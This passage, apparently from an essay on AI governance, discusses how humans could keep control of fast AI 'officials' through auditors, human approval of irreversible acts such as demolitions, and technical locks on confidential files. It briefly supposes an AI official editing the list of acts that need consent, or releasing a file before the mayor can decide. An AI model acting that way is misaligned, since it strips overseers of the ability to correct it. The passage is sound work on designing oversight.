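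Some powers do not depend on being fast. Humans could choose and dismiss both the official and its overseers, set their budgets and decide what the city wants from them. Sandberg points out that societies already have layers that change at different speeds, constitutions more slowly than laws, policies and fashions, and that a break between the layers means a loss of control. Armstrong would also leave judgements about goals to humans, because he thinks people are poor at predicting the consequences of a moral system but good at judging whether they are acceptable. His AI would predict the consequences for humans to judge, which works only if its predictions are honest.

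The usual proposal is that humans should keep the power to approve or refuse irreversible acts, however fast officials run. If a fast official and a fast auditor both misjudge a demolition, nobody can correct the mistake. Sandberg adds that an irreversible choice removes later options, and that people will probably have better information later. Human slowness is therefore less of a drawback for these decisions than for others, unless delay is itself dangerous.

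Irreversible acts can also be few enough for a human to study. If two of an official's 400 daily planning decisions were demolitions, the mayor could spend half a working day on each while the other 398 went ahead. She could visit the building and talk to the neighbours instead of relying only on what the fast parties told her.

Requiring the mayor's consent for irreversible acts would not protect the city from many small, reversible decisions that together became hard to undo, so the fast auditor would still have to watch their combined effect. Humans would also have to control the list of irreversible acts, since an official that could change it could take a demolition off it. And irreversible acts would have to be impossible without the mayor's consent. For example, the computer that holds a confidential file should be unable to release it without her approval, because a fast official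 could otherwise publish it before she had finished reading the request.
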